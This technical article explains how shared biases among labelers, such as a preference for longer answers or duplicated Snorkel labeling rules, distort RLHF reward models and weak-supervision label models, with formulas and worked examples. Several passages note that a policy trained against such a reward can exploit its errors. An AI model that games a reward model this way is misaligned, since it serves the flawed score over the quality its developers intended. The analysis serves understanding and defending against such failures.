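# How correlated errors among heuristic labelers distort learned reward models

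## How several imperfect labelers produce a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on comparisons between responses. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, learns from many of these comparisons to score any response. Developers then train the original language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. The method suits qualities like helpfulness and tone because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

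The method needs many labels. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose approach later systems followed, learned its reward from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. Both figures come from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which has the same title as the survey. Careful human judgment is expensive at that scale, so developers turn to cheaper labelers. A labeler is any source of labels, such as a crowd worker, a hand-written rule, a classifier or a language model. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), for instance, compares human preference data with pairs that one language model wrote and another, Qwen-3-32B, labeled.

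All of these labelers make mistakes, so the usual remedy is to combine answers from several of them in the hope that the mistakes cancel. Some do, but the reward model learns others, and the policy can then earn reward by exploiting them.

### From votes to a score

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk and gets two responses. One is only "about six minutes." The other is four paragraphs long and ends with an answer of twelve minutes. The short response is better. Three labelers vote on the pair: a crowd worker, a judge (a language model prompted to compare the two responses), and a labeling function (a few lines of code that vote by a rule of thumb or abstain).

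The simplest way to combine the votes is to take the majority. A label model estimates each labeler's accuracy from the pattern of votes, without true labels, and weights the votes accordingly. Developers can also leave the votes uncombined and add each one to the dataset as a separate comparison.

The reward model then has to turn choices into scores, and the standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

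P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a preference rate of 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. A preference rate p corresponds to a gap of log(p/(1 − p)). Training maximizes the probability of the recorded choices by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, training is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues explain. If length is one of those features and labelers favor long answers, the regression gives length a positive weight, just as it would for correctness.

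Preference probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so an error that raises all those scores equally doesn't change their ranking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) had to correct for such constant shifts before taking the median or minimum of several reward models' scores.

The formula also rests on an assumption about why labelers disagree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it from raters who each add a personal bias to the true value of each response and then pick the response with the higher total. Bradley-Terry follows if the difference between a rater's biases toward the two responses is drawn independently for every comparison from a logistic distribution centered on zero. A bias that all the labelers share doesn't meet this condition,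 and because the model has no separate term for it, it ends up in r.

### From a score to a policy

One of two common ways to optimize against the score is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no further training. A larger n optimizes more strongly, and researchers measure how far it moves the policy with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log of how much more probable each has become. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists alongside similar ones for other measures of distance. The bound is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The true figure can be lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*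 (2024) compares the formula with exact values in small examples where the divergence levels off. If a prompt has only a few possible responses, the best one turns up after enough draws, and further draws change nothing.

The other way is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, so β sets the price of moving away. The ideal solution has a closed form:

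new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β).

The odds between any two responses therefore change by a factor of exp(gap/β). Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. But it starts from the same objective and Bradley-Terry assumption, so label errors affect the policy in much the same way.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing that order doesn't change which response is selected. Reinforcement learning with a penalty also uses the size of the scores.

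### Two questions about a mistake

Labelers can err on the same pairs even if no property of the responses, such as length, predicts their errors, and the reverse is also possible. Discussions of labeler bias often conflate these two questions, but separating them gives four cases.

When a crowd worker loses concentration and clicks the wrong button, the error is unrelated to the text and nobody else repeats it. Panels of labelers exist to remove this kind of mistake.

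Labelers can also err on the same pair for reasons unrelated to any property of the text. A misprint in a shared answer key would cause such errors, and so does difficulty. Sun and colleagues assume that labelers err more often when two responses are close in quality, and the effect can be large. In one of their worked cases, where both responses come from the same model and the labeler has moderate ability, only 67.5% of the labels are correct. Errors then concentrate on close pairs, where choosing the worse response loses little quality.

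Even when a labeler's error depends on a property of the response, other labelers may not share it. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that two Llama models, used as judges, favored their own summaries. In a panel of judges from several developers, these biases favor different models' summaries and partly offset one another.

The same study also provides an example of the remaining case, an error that is both shared and predictable. Both Llama judges rated model-written summaries above human-written ones, regardless of which model wrote them. If other language models share this preference, adding them to the panel won't offset it. A preference for longer text can work the same way. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) lists it among the documented biases of language-model judges, along with self-preference and sensitivity to the order of presentation.

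A judge that favors whichever response comes first makes a predictable error. Shuffling the order turns this bias into random label flips, because position is not a property of the response and is not an input to the reward model.

The publisher Manning's summary of a textbook chapter on synthetic data describes human preference data as high-noise and low-bias, in contrast to synthetic data. That seems right as a rule of thumb, though human raters can share biases too.

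### What voting does

Suppose three labelers each pick the better response 70% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single labeler.

By Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is better than chance, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the theorem to panels of judges.

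The theorem also applies when each labeler is more likely to be wrong than right. In the egg example, if each of nine labelers independently prefers a wrong but longer answer 60% of the time, the majority prefers it 73% of the time. With 101 such labelers, the figure rises to 98%. Voting strengthens a mild preference that the labelers share, even if none of them copied another.

This also affects the learned reward. If each vote enters the dataset separately, the reward model fits a preference rate of 60%, a reward gap of 0.41 in favor of the wrong answer. If only majority labels enter, it fits a rate of 73%, a gap of 1.01. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by about 58 in the first case and about 25,000 in the second. Part of that difference is only scale, since voting also widens the gaps on correctly labeled pairs, and a higher β would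 compensate for that. But no β would shift the policy toward the correct short answer.

Even a much weaker tilt can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a hypothetical in which a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, who prefer a certain style of response 15 percentage points more often than usual. The overall preference rate rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted gap shifts by 0.12, which multiplies the odds by 3.3 at β = 0.1. Whether strain shifts preferences this way is an open question, and they offer it as a hypothesis to test. The arithmetic holds for a tilt of that size whatever its cause, even if the raters are fully independent.

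### Why random flips keep the order and tilts change it

Suppose chance flips each label with probability ε. A true preference rate p then turns into

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

The distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and its sign stays the same as long as ε is below one half. (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has the same formula in another form, for language models that treat hard choices as a toss-up: with probability α the model tosses a coin, and otherwise it follows Bradley-Terry. Here α is 2ε.)

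The largest reward gaps shrink the most. With ε = 0.2, a preference of 90% is recorded as 74%, and the fitted gap drops from 2.20 to 1.05. A preference of 70% is recorded as 62%, and the gap drops from 0.85 to 0.49. The recorded rate cannot exceed 80% however much better one response is, so the fitted gap between a directly compared pair cannot exceed 1.39.

When every pair of responses appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by their average win rate. Random flips pull these averages toward one half without changing their order, so the ranking stays the same. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a reward with the right order is enough for KL-penalized training to improve on the starting policy, even if the sizes of the gaps are wrong. Best-of-n would pick the same responses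 as it would without the flips, but reinforcement learning would move the policy less for the same β, as if the KL penalty were larger.

All of this assumes enough data, and the amount needed grows quickly with the flip rate. When 40% of labels are flipped, the probability that a label favors a given option is only a fifth as far from one half as it was without flips, so a nearly even comparison needs roughly 25 times as many labels to settle. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit counting as better. Under the usual Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% with no added flips to 73.9% at 20% flips and 58.3% at 40%. With the ramp loss, which limits the influence of any one label, accuracy was still 70.8% at 40%.

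The damage was milder in other experiments. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and reward still followed the trend that the paper's theory predicts, with a slightly looser fit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted a quarter of the labels for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The model was still competitive on two standard benchmarks, but it learned essentially nothing when the labels were entirely random.

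Now suppose the labelers' errors depend on length. In half the pairs, the better answer is also longer, and labelers choose it 80% of the time. In the other half, the better answer is shorter, and they choose it 40% of the time. Their overall error rate is 40%, still below one half. A Bradley-Terry model fits these rates exactly by adding 0.49 to an answer's score for being better and 0.90 for being longer. The four-paragraph answer on boiling an egg therefore scores 0.41 higher than the better, shorter one. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not correct it.

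A second panel could have the same error rates, 20% on half the pairs and 60% on the other half, but with no feature in common among the difficult pairs. Its errors then affect the fit like random flips at an average rate of 40%, and with enough data the reward model learns the general order correctly. The two panels' votes could be statistically identical, but only the first panel's difficult pairs can be identified from the text. An average error rate below one half therefore guarantees little, because the rate has to stay below one half within every kind of pair that the reward model can distinguish.

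The proof by Nishimori and colleagues has the same limit, because it assumes that errors do not depend on the particular responses. One of their motivating examples is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's. This annotator is wrong on every pair where GPT-3.5 did better, and the guarantee does not cover those errors. Giving each labeler a reliability score, a common refinement that Liu and colleagues describe, does not help either. The score multiplies the reward gap by a number specific to the labeler. A low number makes the labeler's choices more random, but it cannot represent a preference for long answers.

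### How much a larger panel can help

Many judges give scores instead of votes, and for scores there is a simple formula for what averaging achieves. Let J judges have errors with the same variance σ², and let every two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(mean error) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0 this is σ²/J, and it falls toward zero as judges join. With any positive ρ it never drops below ρσ². One can express the same thing as an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

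J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which has a ceiling of 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.25, three judges are worth two, nine are worth three, and a hundred are worth slightly less than four. The correlations that researchers find can be higher than this; Kohli measured an average of 0.39 among nine language models. For human raters Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an illustration with 1,000 people in groups of 200 who work under the same conditions. A correlation of just 0.1 within each group reduces them to about 48 effective raters.

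In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is the judge's own. The average error of J judges then has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so Var(c) is the floor.

The correlation between labelers' errors does not show whether the reward model will learn a bias. For one fixed pair of responses, a common tilt shifts the average vote by the same amount whether or not the labelers are correlated. Correlation only affects how precisely the panel measures that tilted average, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress. Over a whole dataset, however, a tilt produces correlation because it raises every labeler's error rate on the same pairs. In the length example, two labelers err together on 20% of all pairs, where independence would predict 16%, which gives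 a correlation of 1/6. The second panel, whose difficult pairs had nothing in common, also has a correlation of 1/6. Both panels therefore have the same effective number of votes, with a ceiling of six, but the reward model learns to favor length only from the first.

If the shared part c is constant across all responses to a prompt, it cancels when those responses are compared. If it varies with the response, it can change which one scores highest, and a policy optimized for high scores can exploit it.

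Disagreement among the judges does not reveal this. In Afrin and Shihab's model, the expected disagreement depends only on u, so a panel can be nearly unanimous and badly wrong. Afrin and Shihab also prove the stronger result that adding a quantity to each response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Analyzing the scores alone therefore cannot separate quality from an error that all the judges share. That requires an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

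## Rules that copy one another in Snorkel's label model

In its simplest form, a label model assumes that labelers err independently of one another, given the true label. That assumption is enough to estimate every labeler's accuracy from the votes alone. When it fails, the model can give the most weight to the worst labelers, because labelers that copy one another agree more often than accurate labelers that vote independently.

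### Accuracy from agreement

The method began with Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which estimated how often each observer errs when the patient's true response is unknown. The user's guide to Stan, a statistical programming language, describes the original task as categorizing doctors' statements about patients' histories. Each observer has a table that lists, for each possible true answer, the probability of every answer the observer might record. The key assumption, according to the tutorial *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that given the true label, the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers.

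A small case shows why this is enough. Suppose there are two labels, equally common, and three labelers who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, then

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, so the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. That gives three equations in three unknowns. For the best labeler, (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a is 90%. (The equations also allow 10%, with the other two labelers reversed as well. Votes cannot rule this out, so a label model has to assume that labelers mostly beat chance.)

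With the same 90% labeler and two identical copies of the 70% labeler, the copies agree with each other on every item, and each agrees with the 90% labeler on 66% of items. The same equations then give an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 66% for the 90% labeler. According to *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015), a high correlation between two classifiers normally suggests that both are accurate, because a classifier that guesses at random doesn't correlate with any other. This inference fails when the classifiers are strongly dependent.

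For larger panels, Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability of each possible true label for each item by multiplying the label's overall frequency by the probability that each labeler would vote as it did. The second recomputes the labelers' error rates, treating those probabilities as fractional counts of true labels. Each round fits the votes at least as well as the one before, but Jaffe and colleagues note that the result depends on the starting point. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the same two steps for combining language-model annotators.

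### Snorkel's three factors

*Data Programming* (2016) applied the idea to labeling functions, and Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) turned it into a working system in *Snorkel*. One of their tasks was to find sentences in medical abstracts reporting that a chemical causes a disease. A typical rule looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It votes true if the chemical comes first, votes false if the disease does, and abstains if the word is absent. Rules abstain most of the time, so in five applications with 11 to 33 rules each, the average item got only 1.2 to 2.3 votes.

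Snorkel's label model gives every combination of votes and true labels a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of factors, each of which is 1 or 0 for a given item. Each rule has a propensity factor, which is 1 if the rule votes at all, and an accuracy factor, which is 1 if its vote equals the true label. Chosen pairs of rules also have a correlation factor, which is 1 if their outputs are the same, whatever the true label is.

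Without correlation factors, a rule with accuracy weight w is right with probability σ(w) when it votes. A weight of 1 gives 73% accuracy, and a weight of 2.2 gives 90%. If both labels are equally common, the log-odds of a label are the total weight of the rules that voted for it minus the total weight of those that voted against it. One 90% rule therefore outweighs two 73% rules that disagree with it, and its label gets a probability of 55%.

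Nobody knows the true labels, so Snorkel chooses the weights that make the observed votes most probable after summing over every possible labeling:

minimize −log Σ_Y p(votes, Y).

Later label models share this objective, the marginal likelihood, and differ mainly in how they parameterize the joint distribution, according to Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*. In the five applications, the learned weights made the labels between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote did. The weights can help only where rules disagree, which is often rare with so few votes per item.

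Label models of this kind are still in use. *SALUS* (2026) uses one to find wrong reference answers in benchmarks for translating questions into database queries. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) generates the rules automatically and combines them with Snorkel. Developers can also write such rules for preference data, and answer length is an obvious basis for one.

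### Five copies against five good rules

Ratner and colleagues give an extreme case in their Example 3.1. Five of ten rules always agree with one another and are right 50% of the time. The other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten err independently estimates the accuracy of the copies at 100% and that of the good rules at 50%.

The likelihood shows why. Assume that the two labels are equally common and that no rule abstains. The copies' shared vote is then a fair coin toss, unrelated to the truth. Under the independence model, the average log-probability of one item's votes is the sum of terms for the hidden label, the copies and the good rules. A fair coin toss contributes log 0.5 = −0.69, while a vote that is right 99% of the time contributes 0.99 log 0.99 + 0.01 log 0.01 = −0.056 on average.

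With the correct accuracies, the model treats the five copies as separate coin tosses, which contribute −3.47. The hidden label contributes −0.69 and the five good rules −0.28. With the wrong accuracies, the hidden label always matches the copies' vote. It still contributes −0.69, but the copies contribute nothing because the label fully determines their votes. The model now treats the five good rules as coin tosses, so they contribute −3.47.

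| Solution | Hidden label | Copies | Good rules | Total per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, correct accuracies | −0.69 | −3.47 | −0.28 | −4.44 |
| Independence, wrong accuracies | −0.69 | 0 | −3.47 | −4.16 |
| Copying included, correct accuracies | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.28 | −1.67 |

The wrong solution fits better by 0.28 in log-likelihood per item. This gap comes entirely from the good rules' occasional slips, because the copies agree perfectly and the good rules only almost perfectly. The votes contain two blocks of agreement, but the independence model has only one hidden variable to account for them. More data makes the result worse, and after 100 items the likelihood of the wrong solution is typically more than a trillion times that of the right one.

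The combined labels then follow the copies and are right 50% of the time. Counting all ten votes equally and breaking ties at random gets about 74% of the labels right. The majority is right whenever the copies are, and there is usually a five-to-five tie when the copies are wrong. A majority vote of the five good rules alone would be wrong on only about one item in 100,000.

The example sounds contrived, and using four copies instead of five makes the right solution fit better, at −3.75 against −4.16. But that threshold depends on the good rules being nearly perfect. With ten independent rules that are each right 80% of the time, a respectable accuracy, three identical coin-tossing rules are enough to make the wrong solution fit better, at −7.62 against −7.73.

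Adding a correlation factor between the copies removes the problem. The model can then count their five votes as one coin toss, and the correct accuracies fit the votes far better than any accuracies could under the independence model. The label model only has to identify which rules are copies.

### How rules come to depend on one another

Ratner and colleagues saw many Snorkel users write dependent rules. Some rules were variations on one text pattern. Others read overlapping inputs, such as the words of a sentence and their dictionary forms, or looked facts up in knowledge bases with overlapping contents.

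*Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a collaborator who had written every word-based rule twice, once for the words and once for their dictionary forms. The two versions were often identical, and performance suffered badly. In another application, most of the 233 rules looked for disease names in parts of one medical ontology, and some of these checked the same part. Bach and colleagues also added copies of a random rule to the chemical-disease task, and the independence model's estimate of the copies' accuracy rose as they added more.

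Rules written by different people can also make dependent errors. Jaffe and colleagues examined more than 100 classifiers that laboratories around the world had entered in a competition to detect DNA mutations. Using the true labels for one dataset, they found groups of classifiers whose errors were strongly dependent.

Rules that are prompts to a language model also share the model itself. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2024) used T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model, for every prompt. Their Spouses task was to decide whether a news sentence reports that two people are married. When an independence model combined the labels from eleven prompts, the classifier trained on the result had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 52.1. Su and colleagues then translated each prompt into another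 language and back, and added these near-duplicates to the original prompts. The score fell to 31.0. The same change lowered the score by only about one point on two spam-detection tasks, so redundancy is not always this harmful. The Spouses result is still a realistic counterpart to the ten-rule example, because the added prompts contained almost no new information and no deliberate error.

### Finding the copies without true labels

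Rules that copy one another agree even when the other rules' votes indicate that they are wrong. Two accurate, independent rules agree only as much as the true label explains, and the other rules' votes give an estimate of that label. Methods for learning the dependence structure look for rules that agree more than the estimated label explains.

Bach and colleagues take one rule at a time and predict its vote from the votes of all the others, summing over the unknown true label. Each possible link between two rules has a weight. A penalty proportional to the weights' absolute size pushes small weights to zero, and links whose weights stay above a threshold go into the label model. The objective is called a pseudo-likelihood because it uses each rule's probability given the others instead of the joint probability of all the votes, which is slower to compute. For 100 rules, this method takes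 15 seconds, while estimating every possible correlation in the full model takes more than 40 minutes.

Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, work with all pairs at once. They start from the covariance matrix of the votes and invert it. If the true label were visible and included in the matrix, the inverse would have a zero for every pair of rules without a direct link. Because the label is missing, the inverse has an extra term:

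inverse covariance of the votes = S − zzᵀ.

S is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero, because only a few pairs of rules copy one another. Its nonzero entries mark those links. The other term reflects the hidden label, which affects every pair. It has rank one, so each entry is the product of two numbers, one for each rule in the pair. The algorithm searches for a sparse matrix and a low-rank matrix whose difference matches the data, a technique called robust principal component analysis.

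Varma and colleagues compared the approaches on four tasks. The figures are F1 scores of the classifiers trained on the resulting labels.

| Task | Rules | Majority vote | Independence | Penalized pseudo-likelihood | Sparse plus low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone tumors in X-rays | 17 | 65.72 | 67.32 | 67.83 | 71.96 |
| Chemical-disease relations | 33 | 47.74 | 54.60 | 55.90 | 56.81 |
| Action or romance films | 5 | 55.21 | 58.80 | 60.23 | 62.71 |
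| People in photographs | 3 | 57.95 | 59.47 | 59.47 | 63.88 |

The largest gain over assuming that the rules are independent is 4.64 points, for bone tumors. There the algorithm found two groups of three rules, one based on the sharpness of the tumor's edge and the other on its shape. In Bach and colleagues' own tests, learned links between rules added 2.6, 1.3 and 0.6 points on three tasks, with the largest gain on the disease task, which had 233 rules.

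Ratner and colleagues also pooled all 125 rules that biomedical researchers had written for the Spouses task at a workshop. With learned correlations, the pooled label model scored 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best single participant's model. The comparison changes both the number of rules and the treatment of correlation, so it does not isolate the benefit of structure learning. Eleven rules that Ratner and colleagues wrote themselves scored 57.4 on the same task, which suggests that much of the pool was redundant.

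### What structure learning assumes

Bach and colleagues prove that their method finds the exact structure if the true process belongs to the family of models under consideration, the real links are not too weak, and each rule's vote improves on the estimates possible from the other votes. Under these conditions, the number of items it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules. Varma and colleagues' method can need fewer items, but their guarantee that the split into sparse and low-rank parts is unique requires many rules. If no rule has direct links to more than d others, there must be at least 41d² rules, and more if accuracies or correlations vary. All four of their tasks had far fewer rules than this. The bone-tumor task, for example, would need 369 and had 17. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work without it. The results indicate that it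 does, but this evidence is empirical and the guarantee doesn't cover these tasks.

A more basic limit is that both methods look for a few linked pairs of rules among many, so no pair stands out if all the rules share a single error. In Jaffe and colleagues' model, classifiers fall into groups, and each member of a group is a noisy version of one unseen source, which is itself right only some of the time. With several groups, comparisons across groups can reveal which classifiers belong together. With just one group, the votes are indistinguishable from those of independent classifiers, with the unseen source in place of the truth. If ten rules all track the length of an answer, each with its own errors, a label model will estimate quite accurately how well each rule tracks length and output the result as the rule's accuracy.

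Difficult items can also make errors coincide without any copying, but Dawid and Skene's model gives each labeler the same error rates on every item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes a later model, GLAD, in which the probability of a correct label is σ(ability × ease), with a separate ease for each item. GLAD covers items on which everyone is close to guessing, but it does not help with items that mislead most labelers. The version described there allows negative ease, which makes able labelers usually wrong on an item, but reversing both the sign of the item's ease and its true label leaves the probability of the votes unchanged. Afrin and Shihab proved that judges' scores have the same ambiguity, and later aggregation methods for judges have to deal with it.

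Some evidence of dependence comes from sources other than the votes. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that analyzes the rules' source code to find which rules share inputs. Su and colleagues compare the language model's internal representations of the prompts and treat similar prompts as likely copies. On the Spouses task with its near-duplicates, removing some of the most similar prompts and linking others brought the score back up from 31.0 to 58.9. Removal alone helps only if few prompts are dropped. On the original eleven prompts, dropping three raised the score from 52.1 to 58.5, but dropping eight reduced it to zero.

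### When more correlations make the labels worse

Each correlation included in the model adds a weight to estimate, and 125 rules form 7,750 pairs that could be correlated. On the chemical-disease task, Ratner and colleagues found that scores improved as they lowered the threshold for including a correlation, until the model overfit. They recommend stopping at the "elbow", the point beyond which the number of selected correlations rises sharply. Stopping there raised the score on that task by 0.7 points. On the pooled Spouses rules, the model at the elbow scored within one point of the best and took 8 minutes to fit, compared with 57 minutes at a much lower threshold.

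*Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) found that including real links between rules in the label model can lower performance. The researchers wrote 135 rules for film reviews, each of which looks for one or two words. Many of the rules depend on each other in obvious ways. For example, "not worth" should override "worth". The researchers used the true labels, which nobody would have in practice, to pick the links with the most evidence behind them. Including the strongest 5 to 15 links helped very slightly, but including more lowered performance. Across the film reviews and a second dataset of biographies, the drop was as large as 8 points of ROC-AUC (the probability, in percent, that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one). Including links found by Bach and colleagues'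 method also lowered the scores.

They tentatively suggest that these rules were already close to independent, so the extra weights mostly added estimation error. That fits the results elsewhere, where structure learning helped on panels with heavy redundancy and did little or some harm on panels without it. Su and colleagues saw both effects in one study. With links from Varma and colleagues' method, the Spouses score rose from 52.1 to 63.9, while accuracy on YouTube spam fell from 94.8% to 93.0%, a drop not much larger than its statistical uncertainty. Rühling Cachay and colleagues advise keeping a small set of true labels to compare label models. That seems sensible, because a few dozen true labels would expose the copies in the ten-rule example, which no number of additional votes would do.

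### From wrong labels to a wrong classifier

Snorkel does not use its combined labels as the final product. It trains another model on them, much as RLHF trains a reward model on preference labels. If the label model puts the probability of "true" at q, the training loss for that item is

q × loss(true) + (1 − q) × loss(false).

An uncertain label thus pulls the classifier less strongly in either direction. On six tasks, classifiers trained this way beat classifiers trained on an unweighted average of the votes by 0.5 to 5.5 points. They also found cases that the rules missed. For example, one sentence reported myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, after a patient received magnesium. All 33 rules abstained on it, but the trained network correctly recognized a causal relation.

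The same ability to generalize can spread the rules' errors if those errors depend on text that the classifier also uses. In the ten-rule example, after the label model has failed, the classifier learns nothing if the copies vote by a real coin toss, because the labels have no pattern. But if the copies vote by whether a certain word appears, the classifier learns to detect that word, even though the copies may still be right only half the time. Snorkel's radiology task offers some protection against this, because the rules use doctors' written reports while the classifier uses only the X-rays. The classifier can reproduce a rule's mistake only if something in the image predicts that mistake.

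Rühling Cachay and colleagues bound the damage. Suppose the true process contains links that the label model leaves out. The trained classifier's expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, then exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

γ + 2 × (total error in the accuracy weights) + (total weight of the missing links).

Here γ is the ordinary error from training on limited data. More unlabeled items shrink γ but do not remove the other two terms. The bound is loose, since a single missing link with a weight of 1 makes it uninformative. It also assumes that the classifier's features carry no information about the true label beyond what the votes provide. Labelers who favor long answers violate this assumption, because an answer they vote for is less likely to be the better one if it is the longer one.

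The probabilities can also be misleading. Developers often keep only labels with a probability above a cutoff such as 0.9. In *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) point out that this works badly if only 60% of those labels are correct. They consider every assignment of label probabilities that is consistent with bounds on each rule's error rate, without assuming that the rules are independent. For any group of items, the lowest and highest average probabilities of a label across these assignments form an interval for that label's true share. The interval contains the true share however the rules depend on one another, as long as the error bounds are correct. In Snorkel's example, error bounds taken from the independence model would be too low for the copied rules.

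## Length, readability and word lists as preference labelers

Snorkel's rules for medical text look for facts stated in a sentence, but a few lines of code cannot check whether an answer about boiling eggs is correct. Rules for preference data therefore have to rely on properties that tend to accompany good answers. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) tested such rules in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*. They used the rules to label preference pairs, combined the votes with Snorkel's label model and trained reward models on the combined labels.

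### The rules and the datasets

The researchers keep the original labels for 2% to 10% of a preference dataset. In this part, they look for properties that differ between preferred and rejected responses and turn them into rules. Each rule compares the two responses in a pair and votes for one or abstains. Five of the properties are length, reading ease, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is), the count of numbers and sentiment. Other rules search for text patterns, and three use lists of offensive or harmful words.

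The label model then uses the rules' votes to label the remaining pairs. A reward model trains on both the original and the rule-made labels, and the baseline is the same model trained on the original labels alone. The reward model is DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model far smaller than those behind current chatbots.

The four datasets were HH-RLHF, UB, UBP and MT-Bench. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains crowd workers' choices between chatbot replies, some judged for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. UB and UBP are two versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. In UB, GPT-4's overall score determines the preferred response, while UBP uses the average of its scores for separate qualities such as honesty. MT-Bench is much smaller, with about 3,300 human judgments of answers from six models to 80 questions.

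### The length rule beats the combination

On the pairs it labeled for training, the label model matched the original label 64.45% of the time on UBP and 52.97% of the time on HH-RLHF, where a coin toss would get 50%. If the errors were random, one original label would carry as much information as about 12 of the UBP labels or about 280 of the HH-RLHF labels. Labeling all of the roughly 160,000 HH-RLHF training pairs with these rules would then provide less information than 600 original labels.

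On two datasets, the combination also did worse than one of its own components. These are the accuracies on the training split:

| Dataset | Length rule alone | Label model |
|---|---|---|
| UBP | 67.43% | 66.03% |
| MT-Bench | 69.97% | 67.82% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the label model, because a rule's accuracy excludes the pairs on which the rule abstains. If a coin toss decided those pairs, the length rule would keep its lead on both datasets as long as it abstained on no more than 8.0% of pairs in UBP and 10.8% in MT-Bench. It abstains less often than that on both, so it stays ahead.

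Accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's labels, which on UBP come from GPT-4. If GPT-4 favors long answers, part of the length rule's 67% accuracy comes from sharing that bias. MT-Bench has human labels, but its six models differ widely in strength. If the stronger models also write more, length partly indicates which model wrote the answer.

### How length can drive several rules

Many of the other rules also depend on length, because a longer answer is more likely to contain numbers, a given text pattern or words on a list.

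For lexical diversity the link is mathematical. A common measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Long texts repeat themselves, so vocabulary grows more slowly than length. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) derives the consequence from Heaps' law, under which vocabulary grows as length L to a power β below 1:

type-token ratio ∝ L^(β − 1).

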